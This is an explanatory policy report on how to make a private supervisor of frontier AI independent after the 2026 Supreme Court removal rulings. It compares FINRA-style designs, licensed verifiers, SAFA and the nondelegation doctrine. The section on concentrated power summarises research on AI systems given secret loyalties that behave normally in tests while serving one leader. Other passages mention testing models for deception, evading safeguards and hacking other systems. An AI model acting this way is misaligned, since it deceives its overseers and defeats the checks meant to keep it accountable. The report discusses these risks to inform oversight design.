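Until June 2026, American law seemed to protect the heads of many agencies from being dismissed without cause. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and Congress set similar limits for dozens of agencies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

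On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. The president needs officers to help carry out the laws, but the power they use is the president's. Voters can hold the president responsible for what those officers do only if the president can dismiss them. Congress therefore may not restrict dismissals. Roberts added that the first Congress understood the Constitution this way in 1789.

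The ruling's reach depends on what counts as executive power. For Roberts, it includes writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies for penalties. An AI agency that set compulsory tests, blocked releases or fined developers would clearly be using it. But he distinguished those powers from merely investigating and informing to help Congress. Congress may therefore still be able to protect the head of an office that only tests models and reports to Congress, although that office could not stop a release.

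The ruling made little difference to the AI testing centre at the Commerce Department, whose head never had the protection from removal that FTC commissioners had. It matters for the agency that Congress might otherwise have built. The closest existing equivalent may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the commission among the bodies whose protections are now vulnerable.

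Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. These measures restrain what an agency does more than they protect the people in it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, pointed out that a president could evade a requirement for members of both parties by dismissing all the commissioners from the other party. If that left the agency with too few members to act, the president would have stopped its work without winning a vote.

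Sotomayor also objected that presidents had always had ways to control agencies besides dismissal. They often choose an agency's chair and influence its budget, and the FTC's priorities had always changed between administrations. Her constitutional argument lost, but this point helps the case for a private body, since it means that even the old protections against dismissal left presidents some control.

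### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, however, the Court limited the president's power to dismiss governors of the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, the first such attempt in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the justices voted five to four to leave Cook in office while the case continued. They held that a president needs a substantial reason to dismiss a governor and must first give notice and a chance to respond. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would have this in mind when they voted.

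That reasoning would apply equally to an FTC commissioner or the head of an AI agency. Its history set the Federal Reserve apart. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and neither was under the president's control. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

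Congress could try to build an AI supervisor on the same pattern. The simplest plan would be to give the job to the Federal Reserve, but that is risky because the majority in *Cook* declined, in a footnote, to suggest that Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. A new agency could have the bank's structure, with 14-year terms and its own income, but it would lack the bank's history. The Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for founding-era precedents when it considers other exceptions, and it is hard to think of one for testing software. A protected federal AI regulator with power over companies would therefore probably lose in court.

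The early banks are a better precedent for a private body than for an agency. Private stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president appointed the other five. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank, wanted it under "a private not a public Direction" so that nobody would suspect the government of manipulating it. But the justices disagreed about whether these banks regulated anyone, so the precedent does not show that the government could give a private board power over AI companies.

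The exception may not be secure even for the Federal Reserve. Trump responded to the ruling by saying that the Court had sent the case back on a "strictly procedural basis" and that he would act immediately (Semafor, *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*). The ruling allows him to try again with proper notice.

### Countries that still protect regulators

Much of this is specific to the United States. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting short the term of its data protection supervisor. A country that protects regulators in this way could create a public AI regulator and bar ministers from dismissing its head at will, which would make the case for using a private body much weaker.

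Governments have mostly not used that option for frontier AI, though. The European Commission, a political body, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. In both places, advocates of independence could ask for a better-protected public regulator before asking for a consortium.

### From an independent board to a private supervisor

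A president ordinarily cannot dismiss the directors of a private organisation. Whether this still holds once the organisation receives a mandate is a harder legal question, and the answer depends on how much government power the mandate carries and how much control the supervising agency keeps.

Politicians can also leave the directors in place and withdraw the mandate. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter and won re-election soon afterwards. Roberts wrote in *Cook* that the bank's independence "was to prove its downfall", since Jackson would not tolerate a national bank he could not control. Advocates can answer that Jackson had to act in public and defend the veto to voters, whereas an official can quickly dismiss one inconvenient director. Abolishing a whole body is also too blunt a way to change one test result. A private board can therefore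 be hard to influence quietly even if politicians can easily abolish it.

Protection from dismissal would be only one advantage of a private board. A month after the *Slaughter* ruling, Mukunda (2026) wrote in *AI has no future without credible regulation* that AI needs a non-partisan government agency guided by expertise. Many people who favour a private body would probably agree if Congress could still guarantee such an agency. They argue that it can't, and that the choice is therefore between an agency the president controls and a body outside the federal government.

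But "something outside the federal government" could be a state regulator rather than a private body. A president cannot dismiss a California regulator, and California already has a law on frontier developers. State regulators answer to politicians too, and Congress could override state law. Still, because states are an option, the argument supports independence from the president more directly than it supports private supervision.

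The argument lacks a premise about who would influence the board in place of politicians. If developers pay the board's salaries and supply most of its experts, they may gain the influence that politicians lost. A private supervisor is the better choice only if capture by companies would do less damage than political interference or would be easier to prevent. The evidence on dismissal does not settle either question.

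### Gadinis's version

Gadinis's shorter version of the argument starts from the claim that, after *Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Gadinis applies this to three very different proposals: Senator Bernie Sanders's cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's office with power to block releases, and the Treasury's plan for a body like FINRA. Gadinis argues that in each, final authority rests with a federal official whom the president can dismiss.

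Gadinis then argues that private supervision could work because companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand, including published safety frameworks and internal review. Microsoft's reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies cannot provide independent confirmation that they followed their own procedures. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to restrain its chief executive, but Gadinis writes that the board "dissolved on contact with him". Gadinis therefore wants an independent board to write standards and outside auditors to check that companies follow them.

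The legal claim is a little too broad, since the Supreme Court ruled only on the FTC and explicitly left questions about some other officials for later cases. But it is sound as a prediction about a new AI regulator with enforcement powers.

If answering to a Treasury official whom the president can remove disqualifies the Treasury's plan, the same objection applies to some degree to any private body whose rules need a federal agency's approval, including the one Thomas proposed. A defender of such a body has to show that the agency's powers are narrow enough that the president gains little from controlling it. Gadinis's account of company procedures doesn't help much with this, because it shows that developers can supervise themselves when they want to, and the difficult cases are those in which they don't want to.

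### The argument from concentrated power

A separate argument for independence concerns what a government could do with advanced AI if it also controlled the body supervising that AI. Most of the reasoning comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Anyone seizing power, or keeping it unlawfully, has always needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

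Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. Developers or officials might build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader rather than to the law. Someone might give a system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests while serving one person or group. Or a few people might have exclusive access to abilities far beyond everyone else's, for instance in planning cyberattacks or political strategy.

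A supervisor could help against all of these. Its evaluators could look for hidden loyalties, check which instructions a military system would refuse, and tell several institutions what the newest models can do. An executive that controlled the supervisor could stop the search or keep the knowledge for itself. Gorsuch worried about a related concentration of power in *Slaughter*: a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but it could now face several under the president's direction.

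This argument applies even if political interference is rare. If interference could permanently end democratic government, even a small chance of that justifies a lot of effort to prevent it. The argument also gives people who trust the current government a reason to support independence, since they cannot know who will control the supervisor in ten years.

One objection is that the heads of AI companies might also seize power. Davidson and colleagues worry about them as well as government leaders, and they could plant a secret loyalty more easily than a president could. Weakening the government's control over supervision might remove the strongest check on these company heads. A consortium would make this danger worse if developers dominated it. It would also need evaluators who could inspect a company's training process without the company's permission.

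A private board also probably couldn't stop a determined leader. A president willing to defy the courts could ignore an unwelcome audit or send agents to seize the board's computers. But a coup usually depends on secrecy in its early stages, so a board with no force of its own could still make one fail by warning legislators, judges and the public in time. To do that, it would need a legal right to report to people outside the executive. Governments are also least likely to give outsiders access to military systems, where the risk is greatest.

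Finally, the consortium would itself concentrate valuable knowledge, because its staff would know the abilities and weaknesses of every frontier model before anyone else. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that rely on spreading access and oversight among several institutions. Their reasoning therefore supports an independent consortium as one check alongside legislatures and courts, and counts against making it the only supervisor.

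## The designs proposed for frontier AI

A private supervisor could be independent of politicians but still serve developers, or it could be independent of both but powerless. The outcome depends on who sits on its board, who oversees it, what it does, how companies come under its supervision, and what happens to a company that refuses. The designs proposed in 2026 differ widely on these points, and several leave at least one unspecified.

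### Designs that follow FINRA

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a government agency would oversee. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google does not say which group would have the majority. Google mentions the Commerce, Treasury and Energy Departments as possible supervisors without choosing one.

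A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google would start with the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, although it considers a count of operations a poor guide to risk. NIST or the FARO would soon replace that threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the FARO wrote the test, its members would have a say in which competitors had to join.

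At first the FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, which sets out the risks it looks for and what it will do about them. A professional audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a significantly new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had complied. A developer could pass such an audit by following a weak framework. Google expects audits against common technical standards to begin after the FARO has adopted some.

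Google also wants to protect audited companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, a company could fix problems before the auditor finalised the report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. There are good reasons to keep security flaws secret, but under these rules the public would rarely learn that a developer had failed an audit. An auditor who sees only prepared documents may also miss whatever the company did not write down.

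Google is vague about what would happen to a developer that refused to join. The precedents it cites include bodies whose rules bind their members, such as FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid. But it also cites the American Medical Association, which doctors do not have to join to practise.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a more demanding design in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would test the models themselves. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and the industry would probably pay most of the cost. Hassabis wants federal oversight but does not name a supervising agency.

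Initially, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Trump's executive order has the same window, though King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the order's testing as limited to cybersecurity. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could hand over a model the day before release and still comply. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. This would apply to foreign models and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

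The body would get its mandate in this second phase, when a developer that refused the tests would lose access to the American market. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready. He also ties the requirement to deployment, so a company could apparently train a dangerous model and use it internally without passing any tests.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk abilities, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Hassabis suggests updating them about every quarter. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opens with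 this power. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Thomas proposes that Congress exempt coordination on safety.

Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called his idea thoughtful, and that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, preferred it to direct government regulation. Support from developers is a little suspicious when they would pay for their own supervisor, but it would also make a law easier to pass.

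The Treasury-backed plan, which the White House was reviewing in July, is the hardest to assess because nobody has published it. Thomas and the Council on Foreign Relations both describe a body modeled on FINRA that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but Gadinis says it would report to a Treasury official. They may be describing different versions. Press reports do not establish who would sit on the board or what a developer would risk by refusing. Thomas grants that no agency has more experience overseeing SROs than the SEC. But the SEC lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for handling secrets that it would need to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

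The Council on Foreign Relations thinks that access and security are harder problems than choosing FINRA as the model. Developers now decide, one release at a time, whether to let outside evaluators in, and a supervisor without guaranteed access could examine only what they chose to show it. Unlike FINRA's inspections, an AI supervisor's would constantly produce information that is itself a national security asset, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. None of the plans above addresses the security problem in detail, although Google says the FARO's staff could hold security clearances.

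### A scheme in detail

Thomas specifies much that the other plans omit. The members of the SRO's majority-independent board would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so no president could expect to replace the whole board in one term.

Member companies would elect the industry's governors together. Thomas prefers this to giving every company a seat because it would keep the board small and make it harder for any single firm to use the board against competitors. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This should produce governors whom developers respect, though it would also let developers keep out their sharpest critics. Since there would be no sitting governors at the start, Congress would have to name the first independent ones in the statute or create a committee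 to select them.

Thomas would form a supervising agency from the part of the Commerce Department's testing centre that evaluates models before release, separating it from NIST, which is not a regulator.

The private body's technical staff would normally draft rules and its board would approve them, but the rules would need the agency's consent to take effect. If the body was slow, the agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write one itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to work because developers would rather write a rule than have one imposed on them. A politicised agency could abuse the power, so Thomas would limit the agency's changes to subjects within the private body's legal remit, require the agency to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes.

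The statute would bind every frontier developer, whether or not it took part. Examiners would inspect companies and try to settle most disputes by getting the problem fixed. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. Each developer would also designate safety officers, who might need a licence from the body before they could sign off on an evaluation. The risk of losing that licence would give officers a personal reason to refuse to sign off when a manager wants to rush a release.

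Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote. American cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign closed model until the body had certified the version they sold. American businesses could deploy only those open-weight models listed on a government register, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the models' safeguards. A determined individual could evade these rules, but Thomas argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

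Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which a levy on companies that sell computing power would cover. Pay is also part of Thomas's case for a private body. Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, Thomas concedes, but it has repeatedly given these features to SROs and never to a direct regulator. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because some American financial regulators already collect fees from the firms they supervise and pay above the normal government scale, though far less than $1 million.

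### Written standards and outside auditors

Unlike the bodies described so far, which would both write rules and enforce them, Gadinis's board would only write the standard and leave the checking to auditors, a pattern that comes from accounting. Members of the international accounting board work full time, have no ties to firms and are paid by a foundation they do not control. Securities regulators can veto appointments but have no other power over the board.

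The law requires companies to follow accounting standards, and according to Gadinis more than 140 jurisdictions require the international ones. A board for AI could get its mandate the same way, one government at a time, so that no single president could abolish it. Politicians would also gain little from quietly controlling it, because it would hold no secret test results and approve no releases.

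But under Gadinis's design, each country's own authorities would still have to deal with a developer that refused or failed an audit. In the US, that authority would probably be a federal agency the president controls. The design therefore protects the content of the standard much better than its enforcement.

Accounting is also easier to standardise than AI safety. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the science of testing frontier models is not settled. Models outgrow the tests, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as a developer changes the system. An early standard would therefore probably cover procedures, like the first audits in Google's plan. Even a procedural standard would be useful in California, which by Gadinis's account registered its AI inspectors in September with no common written standard to inspect against.

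### Licensed verifiers

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers against public goals. The idea grew out of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, in which the government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate, and every developer must buy supervision from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients do badly against the goal.

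The scheme works best where the government can measure the outcome, as with accidents involving driverless cars, which are common enough to count. But a government cannot wait for engineered pandemics to happen before finding out which regulators were lax, so for the worst dangers it would have to judge regulators by their methods. That would require much of the technical expertise that the scheme was supposed to save it from acquiring.

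Dean Ball, an American policy writer, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that chose certification by an authorised private body would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar approach and backed California's SB 813. An early version of that bill, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and damage. How strongly such protection would encourage developers to seek certification depends on how often courts hold them liable, which nobody yet knows.

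Congress has considered a compulsory version. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an earlier draft under which the Commerce Department's testing centre would have licensed IVOs to audit frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, develops the same idea. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs, and the verification duties would apply to "very large" frontier developers.

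The bill sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce them alongside the U.S. Attorney General. This matters for independence because a president could not end enforcement by telling the Justice Department to do nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

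IVOs would have a mandate, but they would be less independent of government than they look, because the under secretary would control their licences and the president can dismiss the under secretary. An official who disliked a finding could threaten the licence of the IVO that made it. Having several IVOs helps only a little, since just one might examine a given developer's models.

Illinois has adopted part of the idea. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). This requirement creates demand for verifiers, but it falls well short of a market of private regulators that the state licenses and judges by results.

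### What the companies are setting up themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds from The Information's account that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

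Three large developers asked for a government mandate and did not get one, partly because other large companies objected. Smaller developers had doubts too. The Straits Times quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A supervisor designed by three competitors will invite this charge even if its rules are fair.

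SAFA would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. As of September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had enough resources and wanted SAFA to supplement its work.

The group was also discussing possible leaders for SAFA, including, according to 李, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. People like these would give SAFA credibility, and some might have no business tie to the three companies. But the companies would have chosen them, so SAFA as currently planned fails the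 test of who controls the board.

SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group did not expect its first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could cover their models later if they reached the threshold. A company that refused would apparently risk only its reputation. No launch was publicly known by early December 2026, but the companies' target date had not yet passed.

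On 29 September, days after these plans leaked, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the title used in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Duball reports that each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and to give its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. The companies also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board-level committee review reports on their progress. The commitment does not create a supervisor, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". He said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with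 bad actors, but left out the FTC, which normally pursues companies for breaking public promises to consumers.

Meta and Nvidia signed this agreement after their chief executives had opposed the version with a regulator, probably because it required little of them, though Zuckerberg called it a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves important questions open.

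SAFA could supply part of what the Joint Commitment lacks. The companies have promised audits, and SAFA would write standards and certify auditors. The combination would closely resemble the first phase of Google's FARO, except that a developer could leave at any time.

### Proposals for a government agency

Other proposals, including those of Senators Sanders and Thune, would have the government itself supervise AI developers. Sanders also wants a pause until the new agency is in place. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill with more modest powers, the Secure AI Development Act. Sen. Warner's office (2026) says it would create a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models.

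According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to register each frontier model and give its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, to the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days before release. Refusing would cost at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. The NSA could not stop a release or order a fix. According to King & Spalding, the NSA's director would only share guidance, which the developer could ignore.

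Political interference would achieve less under this bill than under an agency with the power to block models, because an official could not delay a competitor's product. But the argument from concentrated power counts strongly against the bill, because a president who controlled the NSA would have access to the weights of every frontier model and the results of every test, and no outside body could check how the agency used them.

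Two of the companies behind SAFA have also published plans for federal law. OpenAI argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that voluntary commitments and individual company policies are not enough. According to a commentary on the plan by the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI would start by turning recent state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Thomas notes that OpenAI also regards the Commerce Department's testing centre as the core of expertise to build on. Anthropic's framework, published in the same month, would define frontier developers partly by their finances.

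By July the two companies were close to Google's position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside scrutiny of models before release. All three also favoured American-led bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems that were too dangerous. SAFA as planned would have much less power than these bodies, so it looks like a second choice. However, the companies may not really want the stronger bodies, since they risk little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

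Congress has made little progress. Duball reported in late September that Trump opposed federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson had called consensus "elusive". The FRONTIER Act and Warner's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

### Which designs have both independence and a mandate

Only Thomas's design clearly has both independence from developers and a government mandate, and it is still only a proposal. Google's and Hassabis's plans could have both if their boards had independent majorities and Congress backed the plans. Gadinis's board would be at least as independent as Thomas's, but it would rely on governments to make its standards mandatory. None of the designs makes evaluators and scientists equal members with developers, although Hassabis would put technical experts on the board.

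The table judges independence by who controls the board.

| Design | Board | Supervisor | If a developer refuses | Independent? | Mandate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's FARO | Independent directors and industry, proportions open | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Penalties unspecified | Unclear | Intended |
| Hassabis's standards body | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Federal, agency unnamed | Nothing at first, later no US deployment | Unclear | In the second phase |
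| Treasury-backed plan | Unpublished | SEC, by most accounts | Unpublished | Unclear | Intended |
| Thomas's SRO | Independent majority of two or three | New Commerce agency | Extra tests, closer monitoring, fines, suspension | Yes | Yes, by statute |
| Gadinis's standards board | Full-time members without company ties | Regulators with a veto over appointments | Depends on each country's law | Yes | Only where governments require its standards |
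| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | Varies by organisation | Under secretary who grants licences | Civil penalties | Varies, and officials control licences | Yes, if it passes |
| SAFA | Leaders whom the three companies choose | None | Loss of reputation | No | No |
| Joint Commitment | None | None | Loss of reputation | No | No |
| Warner's bill | None, the NSA does the testing | The government itself | At least $100,000 a day | No | Yes, if it passes |

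## How a government can give a private body authority

A developer can ignore a private supervisor unless a government attaches consequences to the supervisor's decisions. Governments have at least five ways to do this, which differ in how much they can force a company to do and how easily a later government can undo them.

### Five routes

The weakest route is official recognition. A government endorses a private standard as good practice, perhaps by citing it in guidance, but nobody has to comply. Recognition can still matter indirectly, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless may consider whether the developer followed the accepted standard. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI launches, recognition is probably the first thing a friendly administration could offer it.

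A government can also refuse to buy from companies that do not follow the body's standards. Thomas points out that a president could impose this condition without Congress, and that developers who joined early would help set norms that a later statute would probably keep. But the condition binds only companies that want the contracts, so a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere could give them up and release its model anyway. A president could also drop the condition as easily as impose it, or use it against a company for unrelated reasons.

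Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to join that does not depend on selling to the government. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, the protection would cover tort claims (claims for compensation for harm) over customers' misuse of a model, but not claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. In return, Ball wants the certifier to examine the whole company, including research practices and models that only employees use. But if a developer refused, the certifier could only withdraw the certificate, which would leave the developer in the same position as one that had never joined. This route is fairly resistant to political interference because judges would apply the protection in private lawsuits, though officials would still decide who could certify.

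Licences to certify have more force when a statute penalises developers that go without verification, as the FRONTIER Act would. The private verifier decides whether a developer has met the requirements, and the government, not the verifier, punishes a developer that has not.

The strongest route is compulsory membership, in which a statute makes every company in an industry obey a private body. The body can write rules, inspect companies and fine them, and it may also be able to bar them from the industry. Of the five routes, only this one lets a private body itself punish a company that wants neither contracts nor legal protection from the government.

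### A rule and a penalty at FINRA

FINRA's powers rest on the Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed the SEC to register private associations of brokers and oversee them. A broker that deals with the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends its business.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep a record whenever they use AI to recommend an investment. Its staff draft a rule, usually consult committees of brokers, and take the draft to the board. If the board approves it, FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or begin a longer review, and the whole process can take about eight months. The SEC must approve the rule if it finds it consistent with the securities statutes. Some minor changes take effect on filing, but other rules bind nobody until the SEC approves them.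 The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules, though Thomas notes that it rarely does.

If a broker breaks the new rule, FINRA's enforcement staff can demand the firm's documents, because cooperation is a condition of membership. Many cases settle at this point. If the firm contests the charge, the case goes to a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and FINRA's board can review the council's decision.

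The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty, but not increase it. After that, the firm can go to a federal appeals court. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC puts a fine or suspension on hold, but not an expulsion. The exception for expulsions led to a major recent case on private regulators.

### Electricity and horse racing

A 2005 statute made the power-grid standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) compulsory in the United States, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself.

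Thomas considers this a weakness, because FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately. But it also protects technical judgement, because an official who wanted a particular provision in a standard would have to persuade NERC to draft it, and the statute requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. FERC has more power over enforcement. A NERC penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC notifies FERC, which can review the penalty on its own initiative and can also punish companies directly.

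The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the FTC. Five of its nine governors come from outside the industry. Congress gave the authority this role in a 2020 law modelled on FINRA's, but did not give the FTC the power to rewrite the authority's rules. The FTC could reject a proposed rule only if it was inconsistent with the law or with existing rules. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy choices. A federal appeals court struck down the law in November 2022, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite rules.

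FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) describes how the authority punishes doping. A private enforcement unit tests horses and brings charges. A trainer can accept the charge or go to arbitration, then ask an administrative law judge at the FTC to consider the case afresh. The trainer can then ask the FTC's commissioners for a review, which they may refuse, and finally go to court. The penalty stays in force throughout unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. In one case, two weeks after a substance was banned, the authority's investigators found two buckets of it that a veterinarian had left in a trailer. The veterinarian was fined $5,000 and banned from practice for 14 months. The judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

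Courts can also hold a private body with a mandate to the standards of a government agency. Churchill Downs, the company behind the Kentucky Derby, challenged the authority's formula for charging fees after receiving a bill of about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal district court ruled that the statute governing agency decisions applied to the formula, and that the formula was "arbitrary and capricious". An AI supervisor funded by a compulsory levy could face a similar challenge.

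The three agencies have different powers over the bodies they supervise:

| | FINRA | NERC | Horse-racing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervising agency | SEC | FERC | FTC |
| Can the agency write rules? | Yes | No, but it can order a proposal | Yes, since late 2022 |
| Can the agency punish companies itself? | Yes | Yes | No, on one appeals court's reading |
| Does a penalty wait for the agency? | Fines and suspensions do on appeal, expulsions do not | Yes, for 30 days | Only if the judge or the agency suspends it |
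| Can the agency remove board members? | Yes, for cause | No express power | No |

### The private nondelegation doctrine

These differences matter because of the private nondelegation doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the government may give a private party government power only if that party is subordinate to an agency that supervises it.

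The Supreme Court set out the doctrine's basic limits in two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers and their miners agree wages and hours that would bind everyone in their district. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let companies regulate their competitors. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

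In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculate what telecoms companies must pay into a subsidy fund. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court replied that it was enough that the figures needed the agency's consent to take effect, "regardless of how freely given". An agency could therefore usually accept a private AI supervisor's technical judgement, as long as it had the power to reject the supervisor's proposals.

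But the company in that case only made recommendations, and the harder cases concern punishment.

#### Alpine Securities

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through an expedited procedure, alleging that Alpine had violated an earlier order. Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled brokerage would probably go out of business while waiting for the review, so a later victory at the SEC would do little to help it.

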